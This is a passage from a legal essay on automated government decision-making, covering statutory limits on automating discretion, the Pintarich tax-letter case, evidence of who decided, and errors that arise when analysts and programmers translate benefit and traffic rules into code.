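So a French authority may automate a decision that involves some assessment of a person's situation, as long as it wrote the criteria and can explain the result. Germany's general rule would forbid automating the same decision if the official had a choice to make, even if the authority could explain the result clearly.

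### Laws without the limit

Section 2 of the UK's *Social Security Act 1998* draws no line at discretion. It allows "any decision, determination or assessment" that the Secretary of State has to make under the listed benefit laws to be made by an officer or by "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". Unlike an Australian deeming clause, it openly provides for the computer to decide. It does not exclude questions of judgement, such as whether a jobseeker had a good reason for missing an appointment.

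Section 28 of Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since July 2018, allows a decision to be made by one official alone, by several jointly, or automatically ("automatiserat"). The section applies across the state administration, and no field needs a separate authorising law. The Act's other duties still apply, including the duties to investigate a matter properly and to give reasons, so a program that ignored a relevant fact could still produce an unlawful decision. Local councils had to wait until parliament amended the Local Government Act in July 2022, because the old delegation rules assumed that a council committee would pass its powers to a person.

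US tax law makes it easier to impose a penalty by automation than by human decision. Section 6751(b) of the federal tax code requires a supervisor to approve a penalty personally, in writing, before the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can assess it. Congress added the rule in 1998, partly to stop examiners from threatening penalties to win concessions. Some penalties are exempt, including any "automatically calculated through electronic means".

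*Walquist v. Commissioner* (2019), a decision of the US Tax Court, shows how the exception works. A married couple claimed a large deduction that had no basis in law. An IRS program selected their return, calculated the extra tax and a 20 percent penalty, and sent them a letter proposing both. They did not reply, so the program issued a formal notice of deficiency, which a taxpayer can contest in the Tax Court. No examiner had reviewed the penalty, and no supervisor had approved it. The court held that a supervisor's approval was not necessary, because a program had determined the penalty mathematically without a human examiner.

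For an individual, this penalty generally applies if the understated tax exceeds both 5,000 dollars and 10 percent of the correct tax. Someone who owed 30,000 dollars and reported 20,000 has understated the tax by 10,000, which is above both thresholds, so the penalty is 2,000. But a taxpayer can avoid it by showing reasonable cause and good faith, which cannot be determined by arithmetic. Treasury regulations issued in December 2024 address this by ending the exception and requiring a supervisor's approval if the taxpayer disputes the proposed penalty and an examiner considers the reply before the penalty is final.

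### How a points table gets round the limit

A government that wants to automate a discretionary benefit under a German-style limit can change the benefit's rules. Suppose parliament lets the Secretary make regulations that specify who is in need and who must be paid. The Secretary issues a table and sets the pass mark at 60.

| Fact about the claimant | Points |
|---|---|
| Out of work for at least four weeks | 30 |
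| Savings below 5,000 dollars | 40 |
| Savings of 5,000 dollars or more | 0 |
| Pays rent | 10 |
| Has a dependent child | 20 |

The man with the hospital debt has been out of work for two months, rents a flat and has no children. He scores 40 and gets nothing, although he owes the hospital all of his 7,000 dollars. His neighbour is in the same position except that she has 4,900 dollars and no debts. She scores 80 and gets the benefit. The officer has no choice left to make and no margin of assessment, so section 35a's second condition is met and a program can issue both decisions. The Secretary could add a row for medical debt, but that would not help a claimant who spends her savings on care for a sick sister.

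A threshold's legal form affects whether officials must consider exceptions to it. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971), a British ministry with discretion over investment grants had a policy of refusing them for any item costing less than 25 pounds. The company had spent more than 4 million pounds on gas cylinders at about 20 pounds each. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, accepted the policy on the condition that the ministry did not, in Lord Reid's words, "refuse to listen at all". If the ministry had been able to set the threshold in a binding regulation, officials would have had no discretion to make exceptions, and the rule against fettering discretion would not have applied.

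Courts have approved tables of this kind. The US social security agency used to rely on experts who testified in individual cases to decide whether a disabled person could still find work. In 1978 it introduced a grid that combines physical ability, age, education and work experience, and gives an answer for each combination. Carmen Campbell, a former hotel maid with a back condition, lost her claim under the grid and argued that the agency had to identify particular jobs she could do. In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld the grid, holding that an agency may use a general rule to settle questions that do not vary from one claimant to the next, such as how many jobs of a certain type exist. Campbell was still entitled to a hearing on her own abilities, and could argue that the grid did not fit her.

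Britain's immigration system also shifted away from discretion when it adopted a points system for workers and students. Lord Hope described the new emphasis in *R (Alvi) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2012) as "certainty in place of discretion".

A table still contains a judgement about need, made once for everybody by whoever chose 5,000 dollars and left out debts. An administrative court in Naples followed this reasoning in 2022. Stefano D'Ancona recounts in the Italian part of *Case 1* that the court found that the discretionary choice lies in selecting an algorithm's parameters and the way they combine, and concluded that the legal safeguards must apply at that earlier stage.

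There is a reasonable case for making the choice by regulation, because a regulation is public, parliament can debate it, and a court can strike it down if it conflicts with the statute. None of this is true of an unwritten habit in a claims branch or a figure a programmer entered without telling anyone. But a regulation disadvantages people whose circumstances its drafters did not foresee. The limit on discretion does not protect them, because it only determines what software may do under existing law, and governments can rewrite the law to suit the software.

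### Consistency and the individual case

The limit also assumes that human discretion is worth protecting, and evidence from US asylum decisions gives reason to doubt that. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analysed large sets of these decisions, including about 140,000 by 225 immigration judges. In the Miami immigration court, one judge granted asylum to 5 percent of Colombian applicants and another granted it to 88 percent. Some of the difference could reflect the cases each judge received. But courts generally assign cases without regard to their merits, so the claims themselves are very unlikely to explain a gap of 83 percentage points, and for many applicants the choice of judge probably mattered more than anything they said.

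In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argue that US agencies could lawfully hand more of this work to machine learning. One obstacle is the constitutional rule that Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow when delegating power to it. They reply that a machine-learning system cannot run without a mathematically stated objective, such as minimising a certain kind of error, so officials have to specify their goal more precisely than they would for a human subordinate. They also argue that the courts' distrust of delegation to private bodies does not carry over to algorithms, which have no business interests of their own. They reach similar conclusions on due process, discrimination and transparency, provided that agencies use the systems with care and officials stay in charge of them.

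Their argument is convincing for questions with a checkable answer, such as whether a shipment contains contraband. It is weaker for asylum, where the legal test is a well-founded fear of persecution. Usually nobody finds out what would have happened to a successful applicant if sent back. Engineers would therefore have to train the system on past decisions, including those of the two Miami judges with grant rates of 5 percent and 88 percent. The system would apply a blend of their standards consistently, but there would be no assurance that its decision in any given case was right.

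Treating applicants consistently is also different from considering each person's case. A program that refused every Colombian applicant would be perfectly consistent, but it would not meet the duty in *British Oxygen* to be willing to consider facts that the policy left out. The man with the hospital debt objects that the points table treats him exactly like everyone else with 7,000 dollars. His advocates should not overstate the benefits of a human decision, though, because a judge who refuses 95 percent of applicants may not be considering their cases either, and a person's signature on a decision is poor evidence that anyone did.

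The German tax return and the American penalty rule are compromises in which software applies the rule to everyone and a person takes over when somebody raises a point the rule did not cover. This keeps most of the speed and consistency and reserves officials' time for the cases that need it. But it works only for people who know they can object, understand what to say and answer in time, and someone dealing with unemployment and a hospital bill may well leave the letter unopened.

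## Computer output with no authorising statute

Agencies also send computer-generated letters under powers that no provision authorises a computer to exercise. If such a letter departs from what the official intended, or if no official considered the case, a court has to work out from general principles whether anyone made a decision. The leading Australian case is the Federal Court's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018).

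### The letter to Joseph Pintarich

Joseph Pintarich filed his tax returns for 2010 to 2013 late. In November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) sent him a statement of account for A$1,156,787.72. About A$821,000 of that was tax, and about A$335,000 was the general interest charge, which the law adds to overdue tax. His accountant asked the ATO to remit (cancel) all the interest. The Commissioner of Taxation may do so if "satisfied", for example, that special circumstances make it fair and reasonable. The Commissioner had delegated this power to a Deputy Commissioner, who had authorised Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart, to use it in the Deputy Commissioner's name.

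Pintarich and Celantano spoke by telephone in early December. Pintarich remembered Celantano telling him that if he paid by February "it will all be over and done with", and he asked for that in writing to take to the bank. Celantano's note of the call records a narrower offer, that Pintarich would pay the tax in full while the ATO considered the interest. Justice Tracey, the trial judge in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2017), thought the two accounts could be reconciled if "it" meant only the dispute over the tax. He accepted that Pintarich might have understood "it" to mean the whole debt.

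Celantano then keyed details into a computer template, and the system produced a letter dated 8 December 2014 with the Deputy Commissioner's name at the bottom. The letter read "We agree to accept a lump sum payment of $839,115.43" and described the sum as a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. The sum was enough to cover the tax and roughly $17,000 of interest. Celantano did not read the letter before it went out, and at the trial he could not explain how the sentence about interest had got into it. He may have had no chance to catch the mistake. According to a later ATO statement in Accountants Daily, a trade news site, the system did not let the officer view or alter the letter before it was sent.

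Pintarich's bank relied on the letter to lend him money, and he paid the full sum on the due date, 30 January 2015. When his accountant asked what had happened to the rest of the debt, Celantano replied that he was still reviewing the request about interest. In May the ATO refused most of that request and demanded $344,604.90. By August the debt had grown to $361,222.47, and a second Deputy Commissioner wrote that the December letter "was issued in error". In May 2016 the ATO cancelled part of the interest, partly because the letter had led Pintarich to borrow.

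He therefore challenged the May 2016 decision, even though it was partly in his favour. He argued that the ATO had already used its power in December 2014, so there was no interest left to decide on.

### Two elements, and a dissent

Justice Tracey dismissed the case, and Pintarich appealed to three judges of the same court. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, the majority, agreed with him that the letter, read naturally, meant the ATO would accept the lump sum in settlement of both the tax and the interest. They still ruled against him, holding that a decision to remit interest needs "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as "an objective manifestation of that conclusion". The letter was the outward act, but nobody had gone through the mental process. Celantano had concluded only that Pintarich could have until 30 January to pay. He did not think he could cancel that much interest,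 because an internal policy set a limit of 75,000 dollars for officers at his level, although his legal authority had no limit.

The majority took their two elements from a refugee case in which a tribunal member had signed his decision and the applicant's adviser sent in more arguments later the same day. Everyone in that case accepted that the member had reached a conclusion, and the only issue was when it became final. The majority saw no reason not to apply the same description where the conclusion was missing, though they accepted that it might not suit every kind of dispute.

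They also accepted that the result might seem unfair and could leave people unsure whether to rely on official letters. But they thought the facts were unusual and unlikely to recur often, and noted that an agency would normally need evidence that a letter did not reflect a real conclusion.

Justice Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether Celantano's conduct fell within the agency's normal practices, and whether the world at large would understand the outward act as a decision. The ATO had assigned the request to Celantano, who had the authority to grant it and meant to send a letter. Kerr compared him to an officer who dictates a letter, gets it back with the wrong text and signs it without checking. Kerr's test would still exclude some acts, such as a dog catcher issuing a tax demand.

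Kerr's main worry was that an agency could disown a decision by pointing to a gap between what its officer thought and what its letter conveyed. He mentioned the bank, which had made a loan it might otherwise have refused. He also doubted that such cases would stay rare, since departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk, and he wrote that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static".

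The wording of the statute supports the majority, because it is hard to see how an officer can be "satisfied" that cancelling a debt is fair when he does not know he is cancelling it. Kerr's argument about evidence is stronger than the majority's, because the person who receives a letter can see only the outward act, while the agency employs the only witness to the mental process. His approach would also have left the ATO a way to correct its mistake, which was to argue that the December decision was so legally flawed that it had no effect. The ATO chose not to argue this.

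At the hearing, the judges raised two other possible grounds, contract and estoppel. Estoppel can stop someone from going back on a statement that another person has relied on to their detriment. All three judges refused to let Pintarich add these grounds on appeal, because the ATO might have called different evidence if he had raised them at trial. So the court never decided whether the letter bound the ATO as a promise.

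### An automated approval and an automated refusal

Celantano was at least working on the file. Suppose instead that a welfare department lets a program grant and refuse benefits by itself, with no provision authorising this, and the man with 7,000 dollars and a hospital debt applies.

If the program approves his claim, there is an outward act but no mental process, so under the majority's test there is no decision to grant the benefit. The department could stop paying him and might try to recover what it had paid. Under Kerr's test there is probably a decision, provided that the department normally issues approvals this way. This is uncertain because Kerr relied partly on Celantano's authority, and here no officer acted. The man could still lose the benefit, because the department could argue that the approval was unlawful when nobody had been satisfied of his need. But the department would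 have to make that argument openly, and could not just announce that no decision had been made.

If the program refuses him, there is again no decision under the majority's test, so he may have nothing to challenge under the main judicial review statute. On Kerr's approach he could challenge the refusal, and he would have a good case because nobody considered his debt.

Critics object that an agency may disown an output that helps a citizen, even though the citizen may be unable to challenge one that hurts him. In *HTI submission Use of ADM by Government* (2025), the Human Technology Institute argues that under the majority's reasoning, the more automated a process is, the more immune it is from review, and that agencies might automate to avoid scrutiny. Ng (2021), in *The Rise of Automated Decision-Making in the Administrative State*, sees the same perverse incentive. She argues that under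 the majority's test, an officer who decides with the help of a program still makes a reviewable decision, but a program that decides without human involvement probably does not.

In strict law the test treats both outputs alike, but in practice they leave the claimant in different positions. Someone who applies for a benefit starts without it, and remains without it if the refusal does not legally exist. He could argue that his claim is still undecided and ask a court to make the department decide it, since Australian law allows a challenge to a failure to make a decision where there is a duty to make one. He would get a decision only after litigating whether the department had already made one.

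The result changes when the agency needs a decision to take something away. If an official must reach a conclusion before a visa can be cancelled, and a program sends out the cancellation without anyone having reached one, the majority's reasoning suggests that the person still has the visa. Agencies therefore have less to gain from avoiding "decisions" than the critics imply. The critics' complaint is strongest for people who, like Pintarich, are asking for something.

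It also depends on extending the case. The majority had to decide whether the ATO had used its power to remit interest, and they said earlier cases about which decisions are reviewable gave little or no help. A later court could confine the mental-process test to the question of whether a power has been used. A claimant might also rely on the High Court's constitutional power over "officers of the Commonwealth". Ng notes that courts have read this phrase as requiring a natural person who holds a formal appointment, which a program is not. A claimant could perhaps bring the claim against the officials responsible for the program instead, but no case had settled the point when Ng wrote in 2021.

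### What happened after the case

The High Court refused to hear a further appeal on 17 October 2018 because it saw insufficient prospects of success. Such a refusal does not endorse the majority's reasoning. *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (Huggins, 2018) called the refusal a missed opportunity to reconsider what counts as a decision. Senators questioned the ATO about the case a week later, and a Deputy Commissioner agreed it was "a bad look" (Campbell, *Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*, 2018).

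The ATO then published its own account of the case, which the law firm Sladen Legal quotes at length in *ATO Decision Impact Statement on Pintarich*. In the ATO's view, the majority only applied settled law and set no wider rule for automated decision-making, because an individual officer was responsible for the decision. That is a fair description of the facts, because the computer wrote a letter but did not assess anybody's claim. The ATO also replaced the unclear wording, but it advised people to consider all the facts and evidence, not just a document, when judging whether a decision exists. Sladen Legal found this troubling because it leaves the taxpayer to find out what the ATO has decided. Few taxpayers could have discovered that Celantano misunderstood his own authority.

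The ATO also disclosed that it had used the same template 82,217 times in the 12 months to October 2018. Most of those letters were presumably accurate, but even a small error rate would produce many cases like this one.

Later courts have added little. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright noted in a guide to automated processes that no significant judgment on them had followed *Pintarich*. *The adequacy of judicial review*, by the law firm Hall & Wilcox, rates the prospects of getting an automated decision reviewed under the main judicial review statute as "not promising". In 2025 the Human Technology Institute still described the law as uncertain and asked parliament to legislate that automation does not count against treating an action as a decision. Ng would put a similar amendment in the judicial review statute, so that parliament need not amend every Act that creates a power.

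The ATO's power to cancel interest, which Pintarich wanted it to use, has since become more contentious. The Tax Ombudsman's *In the interest of fairness* (2026) reports 126,000 requests to cancel interest in the 2025 financial year, of which the ATO granted about 96,000. A taxpayer who disagrees with a refusal cannot go to the tribunal that reconsiders most government decisions. The ATO will now look again at a refusal if the taxpayer explains what it got wrong, but the only formal challenge is in the Federal Court, where the meaning of "decision" matters most.

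### Steps on the way to a decision

Australian law had already limited review in another way. In *Australian Broadcasting Tribunal v Bond* (1990), the broadcasting regulator had found after an inquiry that the businessman Alan Bond was not a fit and proper person to hold a broadcasting licence, and that the companies he controlled were therefore no longer fit to hold theirs. The High Court held that a reviewable decision is generally one that is "final or operative and determinative", at least in a practical sense. A conclusion that an official reaches on the way to such a decision does not ordinarily qualify.

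The finding about the companies was reviewable because the statute made it a condition of the regulator's power to act against their licences. The finding about Bond was only a step in the reasoning, so it was not reviewable. This rule is meant to stop well-funded companies from holding up an inquiry for years by suing over every intermediate finding.

*Bond* matters for software because much software works on the intermediate steps of a decision. Suppose a program gives the man with the hospital debt a risk score and sends his file to a team that handles suspicious claims. The score may largely determine what happens to him, but he probably cannot challenge it until somebody refuses his claim. The Human Technology Institute describes a real instrument that scores how employable a jobseeker is likely to be. The score sets their level of service and affects how the system manages them afterwards.

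Once he is refused, the man can ask the court to examine the score, provided he knows it existed. If the officer treated it as conclusive, she may have fettered her discretion or failed to consider his circumstances. A claimant may also struggle to show that there was a decision to challenge. Under *Bond*, an automated score may come too early in the process to count as one, and under *Pintarich*, an automated refusal may not count because no person reached a conclusion.

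### Canadian visa officers and their spreadsheet

Courts elsewhere have mostly found that an official made the decision with a machine's help, and so have avoided the question of whether a machine can decide. The Estonian court did this with felling permits, and Canada's Federal Court has done it with Chinook, a tool that the immigration department built in Microsoft Excel. Chinook displays details from the department's main case system in a spreadsheet, so that an officer can work through many applications without opening each file screen by screen. It can also generate standard wording for the officer's notes. The department says that Chinook contains no artificial intelligence and that officers make every decision.

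In *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023), an officer refused an Iranian man a permit to start a business in Canada, doubting that he would leave at the end of his stay. The applicant argued that software had produced the refusal, and that the court could not call it reasonable until the department explained how the software affected outcomes. Justice Brown upheld the refusal. He accepted that the decision "had input assembled by artificial intelligence", a description the department would reject, but held that this input made no difference. The evidence was that a visa officer had made the decision, and the court's task was to examine whether that decision was fair and reasonable.

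Courts responded in much the same way to applicants who raised Chinook in later cases. In *Raja v Canada* (2023), the court again rejected the complaint that using the tool was unfair in itself. An applicant needs to show how the tool made the handling of their own case unfair.

This approach has a clear advantage over the majority's in *Pintarich* because the applicant always has a decision to challenge. Canadian courts test that decision mainly by its reasons, under the Supreme Court's judgment in *Canada v Vavilov* (2019). If an applicant sends proof of a job, a house and three children at home, and the refusal contains only a stock sentence about weak family ties, a judge can set the refusal aside without knowing who or what chose the sentence.

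The approach works less well when the reasons are adequate. A court that asks only whether the reasons justify the result will not find out whether the officer weighed the evidence or accepted the software's wording. Under *Florea v Canada* (1993), Canadian courts also presume that a decision-maker considered all the evidence unless the applicant shows otherwise. That presumption is less obviously sound for an officer looking at a row in a spreadsheet than for a tribunal member with one file on the desk, though officers can and do open the full file.

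### The one who decides must hear

The US Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem long before computers. In 1933 the Secretary of Agriculture issued an order setting the maximum prices that agents at the Kansas City stockyards could charge for selling livestock. The statute entitled the agents to a "full hearing". They alleged that the Secretary had signed the order without hearing or reading any of the evidence, and had relied on what his staff told him.

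In the first *Morgan v United States* (1936), the court held that this allegation, if true, would make the order invalid. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear", meaning that the person who made the decision had to consider the evidence. An examiner could still take the evidence, and subordinates could sift and analyse it.

The agents then had to prove their allegation, so they questioned the Secretary. He testified that he had dipped into the record, which ran to more than 10,000 pages of testimony, "to get its drift", and that he had read the briefs and talked to his staff. In the second *Morgan* case (1938), the court struck down the order for a different reason, that the agents had never had a fair chance to see and answer the government's claims against them. It also said that judges should not probe the Secretary's mental processes if he had given the hearing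 that the law required.

The fourth case, in 1941, turned that remark into a firm rule. The Secretary had set the prices again, and the agents' lawyers had questioned him at length about how he studied the record and what part his subordinates played. Justice Frankfurter wrote that the questioning should never have happened. Nobody may cross-examine a judge about how he reached a judgment, and Frankfurter thought officials deserved the same respect.

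The *Morgan* cases therefore impose a duty but remove the most direct way of proving a breach. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v Volpe* (1971), the court made exceptions, allowing officials to be questioned after a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour, or where the agency had left no other explanation of its decision. But an officer who approves a program's recommendations too quickly is not usually acting in bad faith, and the program will have produced an explanation.

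Without the rule, every losing party could question the official, so senior officials would spend much of their time as witnesses, and staff would stop giving them frank advice in writing. But the rule assumes that the official has a line of reasoning to protect. When a party complains that there was none, the rule excludes the evidence that could settle the matter.

### Proving who decided

De facto delegation is hard to prove in all three countries. In *Davis*, written instructions showed that officials were closing requests themselves, but a claimant who receives a refusal with an officer's name on it has no such document. Huggins explains that Australian courts also start from a presumption of regularity, meaning they presume that an official who purports to use a power has met the conditions for using it.

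In Pintarich's case, the agency wanted to prove that its officer had not made a decision, and it had the evidence it needed from the officer, his telephone notes and his later memos. Usually it is a claimant who wants to prove this about a refusal, and the claimant must get the evidence from an agency with a strong incentive to insist that its officer did decide. Even an honest officer may not be much help, because after several hundred similar files she is unlikely to remember the one in dispute and may sincerely believe that she gave it proper thought.

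Time records can sometimes help show whether an official properly considered a case. In *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017), Australia's immigration minister had personally cancelled two men's visas. The evidence showed that he had at most 43 minutes to consider both cases and a large volume of documents, and he did not testify. The Full Federal Court inferred that he had not given the cases the active thought the law required, and it set aside both cancellations.

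Software keeps far more precise records than a minister's office. A log might show that the officer opened the man's file at 10:14:05, never clicked on the hospital bill, and confirmed the refusal nine seconds later. That would be strong evidence that she did not consider his debt. A log showing four minutes on the file would prove much less, because she could have spent them reading the bill or answering an email. Her average time per file would be even weaker evidence. An officer who closes 400 files in an eight-hour day averages 72 seconds on each, which may be plenty for a claim from someone with no savings but too little for his.

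The department holds these logs, if it kept them. The man has to suspect that a program was involved before he can ask for them. He then has to persuade a judge that his suspicion is more than a guess, which is difficult without the logs.

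## Turning legal rules into code

Someone chose the 5,000-dollar threshold long before the man with the hospital debt made his claim. If the program rejects the claim, the most important choice may have happened in a project meeting, which a log of the officer's clicks won't record.

In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described how discretion moves within an agency as it automates. In a street-level agency, an officer meets the claimant and judges the case. In a screen-level agency, the officer types the facts into a program that largely determines the result. In a system-level agency, software handles the routine cases, and the remaining staff mostly design the system, manage it or answer questions about it. Bovens and Zouridis concluded that the people who turn law into software gain much of the discretion that front-line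 staff lose. Their examples were Dutch student grants and traffic fines, which agencies process in bulk. The account fits that work better than it fits policing or child protection.

### From statute to program

Suppose a statute reduces the man's benefit by 50 cents for every dollar of "income in a fortnight" above 200 dollars. He finds casual work and earns 200 dollars in each of two fortnights, but his employer pays him all 400 dollars on one day in the second. How much he loses depends on choices people make at five steps.

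1. Parliament passes the statute. It chooses a fortnight over a week or a year, and has full authority to do so. But its wording leaves open whether income counts when the man earns it or when he receives it.
2. Policy officers write the manual. They decide that income counts when he earns it, so he loses nothing. A senior official with power over benefits will often approve the manual, though a court can still reject its reading of the statute.
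3. Analysts write the specification, which describes what the programmers must build. The only wage data they have is a feed from employers with the date and amount of each payment. The analysts, who may work for a contractor, therefore write "add up all payments dated within the fortnight". The man now has 400 dollars of income in the second fortnight and loses 100 dollars of benefit. A project board signs off the specification. An official with power over benefits may sit on the board, but she could easily approve a 300-page document without noticing that one line reverses the manual.
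4. Programmers write the code. They settle whatever the specification leaves open, such as what to do when an employer corrects an earlier figure. Testers compare the program with the specification, so the 100-dollar loss passes the test. Often nobody with legal authority reads the code.
5. A maintenance team updates the program. Perhaps parliament raises the 200 dollars to 220, or a court rules that income counts when earned. Somebody has to decide how soon to change the program and whether to recalculate old cases. A manager who controls the budget, but has no power over benefits, may make that decision.

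The analysts at step 3 changed the rule because of the data they had, and may never have considered the legal question. The programmers were unlikely to catch the mistake because they were working from the specification.

*One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026) describes how a faulty specification changed who won a council seat in New South Wales. The law on electronic vote counting did not make clear which transfer of votes counted as the "last" when several candidates won seats at the same count. The official specification gave one rule in its prose and another in its pseudocode (a rough outline of the program), and the certified software followed the defective one.

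Even a rule made at the proper level can produce a bad result. In the UK, regulations for universal credit, the main working-age benefit, count wages in the monthly period when a person receives them. Four single mothers were paid monthly, but their employers paid early when payday fell on a weekend or bank holiday. Two months' wages then counted in one period and none in the next, so their benefit swung sharply. In *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Johnson* (2020), the Court of Appeal accepted the government's reading of the regulations but held that failing to adjust them for this predictable problem was irrational. The women could challenge a published regulation, whereas the man with the casual job would have to find one line in a specification.

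### Fifty-two programmers and one speed limit

In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, a paper presented at Stanford Law School in 2013, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues tested whether programmers have to interpret even a seemingly clear rule like a speed limit. They gave 52 programmers the same driving data and asked each to write a program that would find speeding violations and issue mock tickets, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013).

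Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) describes an experiment in which third-year computer science students at the US military academy at West Point had two weeks to write code that applied speed limits to driving data. The speeds came from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius, and the researchers compiled the speed limits by hand. One group had to implement the letter of the law and another its intent. A third worked from a detailed written specification, which a computer scientist and an attorney had checked for accuracy.

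The programs issued anything from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. Programmers can reasonably code the same limit in different ways. Suppose a car travels at 57 miles an hour in a 55 zone for ten minutes, and the sensor records its speed every second. A program that treats each reading as an offence issues 600 tickets. A program that treats the ten minutes as one continuous offence issues one ticket, and a program that allows drivers a margin of 5 miles an hour issues none.

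Some of this variation arose because the researchers gave the programmers different instructions, and a police force would surely notice 600 tickets for one commute. But it might not notice whether a contractor had set the margin at 5 or 7 miles an hour, a choice that could decide whether thousands of drivers are fined. The researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads where their own programs were used to issue tickets. All said no except one, who said she would if she could write in an exemption for herself.

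The researchers recommended careful specifications and rigorous testing. According to Robohub, they also warned against outsourcing the coding of law, because small details can require decisions by someone with rule-making authority. A specification reduces the programmers' freedom by giving the choice to whoever writes it, and that person may have no more authority than the programmers.

Laws that legislators wrote for human enforcement pose a further difficulty. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) argue in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* that human inefficiency is worth preserving, partly because it protects people from perfect enforcement. Police commonly ignore a driver who is slightly over the speed limit, and a legislature may have set the limit with that in mind. Software removes this leniency unless somebody writes it back in, which requires deciding how far over the limit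 a driver can go without penalty.

### Adding a lawyer to the team

An obvious remedy is to have a lawyer work with the programmer. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) tested this with 15 teams, each of which turned an extract from the US Bankruptcy Code into a tool that asked people about their debts and predicted whether the extract applied to them. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student.

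The extract covers three kinds of debt that bankruptcy generally does not cancel: debts from fraud, family support payments and student loans. Courts consider each debt separately, so someone with two kinds needs advice on both. Only two of the 15 tools advised on both, one from the nine computer science teams and one from the six mixed teams. Several teams thought a fraudster could escape repayment by taking out a student loan. One computer scientist said this "doesn't seem right", but accepted it because that seemed to be what the text meant.

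The law students generally understood the statute better, but problems arose when they had to explain it. Most wrote an outline or drew a flowchart for their partner, and many of these did not make clear what should happen to a person with several kinds of debt. The computer scientists then treated the outline as final. When one law student pointed out that the tool jumped to the wrong question, the programmer replied that any problem was in the outline, and the team did not change the tool. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing.

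The extract also contains the phrase "undue hardship", which is roughly as open to interpretation as "in need". A court can cancel a student loan if repaying it would cause undue hardship, and judges have developed tests for deciding when it would. None of the nine computer science teams recognised the phrase as ambiguous. Six simply repeated it to the user, and one left the exception out, so its tool treated every student loan as impossible to cancel. Five of the six mixed teams used the judges' tests but turned them into stricter questions with definite answers. As a result, a debtor could have read that he had no chance in court when he had a reasonable one.

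With only 15 teams, the study cannot establish whether a lawyer lowers the error rate. The participants were mostly students who had at most five hours, and Escher and colleagues caution against applying the results to large, well-funded projects. The more useful finding is that errors got through because a legal expert can understand a rule perfectly and still write an incomplete outline, and a test against that outline will not reveal what is missing.

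### Wrong rules in working systems

Programmers made mistakes of this kind on a much larger scale in the Colorado Benefits Management System, which handled claims for food assistance, medical cover and other help. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the law professor Danielle Citron reported that they had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system. One rule refused food assistance to people with drug convictions, contrary to Colorado law. Another made the system ask applicants whether they were "beggars". Escher and colleagues note that this word appeared in no legal text or administrative guidance.

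Ryan Calo and Citron conclude in *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) that programmers embedded wrong rules in benefits systems mostly through mistakes or inattention. Citron's legal objection applies whether or not the errors were intentional. A US agency that wants to change a binding rule must generally publish a proposal and invite comments, and the programmers had in effect changed hundreds of rules without anyone taking these steps.

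Court records suggest that the problem extends well beyond Colorado. In *How Do Algorithmic Decision‐Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail?*, Gules-Guctas analysed the official files of 71 federal and state lawsuits contesting algorithm-based decisions about disability, unemployment or food assistance. Gules-Guctas attributes departures from the law to flawed data, problematic design choices and inherent limits of the systems.

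In the benefit example, another worker's wages on the man's record would be flawed data. Counting his wages on payday would be a design choice, as was the failure of Michigan's fraud system to distinguish fraud from innocent mistakes. A system that could not take a hospital debt into account would have an inherent limit. These causes can overlap, since building the system without a field for debts was also a design choice.

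The 71 dockets include only disputes that reached a court, so they cannot be used to calculate an error rate. A claimant who loses 100 dollars because of a line in a specification will probably never sue, and a system that works well produces few lawsuits. *Complexity, errors, and administrative burdens*, a study of US unemployment insurance, offers broader evidence. It found that automation improved accuracy in simpler programmes but could increase errors in more complex ones. We would expect this pattern if errors arise in translating rules into code, because analysts and programmers have more to interpret when a rule is complicated.

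### Private suppliers

Private companies often do this interpreting, and they have interests of their own. A supplier with a fixed-price contract earns more if it finishes quickly or reuses code it wrote for another state. Escher and colleagues cite evidence that government contractors often leave testing out of their proposals to submit lower bids.

US constitutional law limits the transfer of public power to private bodies. In *Carter v Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a statutory scheme that let the larger coal producers, by agreement with miners' representatives, set wages and hours for the whole industry. A small producer could have to follow terms its competitors had chosen. The court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because the power went to private people whose interests might conflict with those of the businesses they regulated.

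The court was more accommodating in *FCC v Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission makes telecommunications companies pay into a fund that subsidises phone and internet services. A private non-profit company administers the fund and estimates how much it needs, and the Commission uses the estimates to set the rate that companies pay. Under the Commission's rules, the estimates count as approved if the Commission takes no action for 14 days. The challengers complained that in practice the Commission accepted whatever the non-profit proposed. The court upheld the arrangement by six votes to three, finding that the non-profit was subordinate to the Commission and that the Commission kept the power to decide.

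A software supplier is usually in a safer position than either the coal producers or the fund's administrator, because its contract gives it no power over claimants. It delivers a program, the agency accepts it, and the refusals go out in the agency's name. If a court asks only who formally holds the power, it will find that the agency does, even when the supplier's analysts decided that wages count on payday. A claimant could rely on the D.C. Circuit's warning against rubber-stamping an outsider's view, but would need evidence that the agency had never examined the rule for itself.

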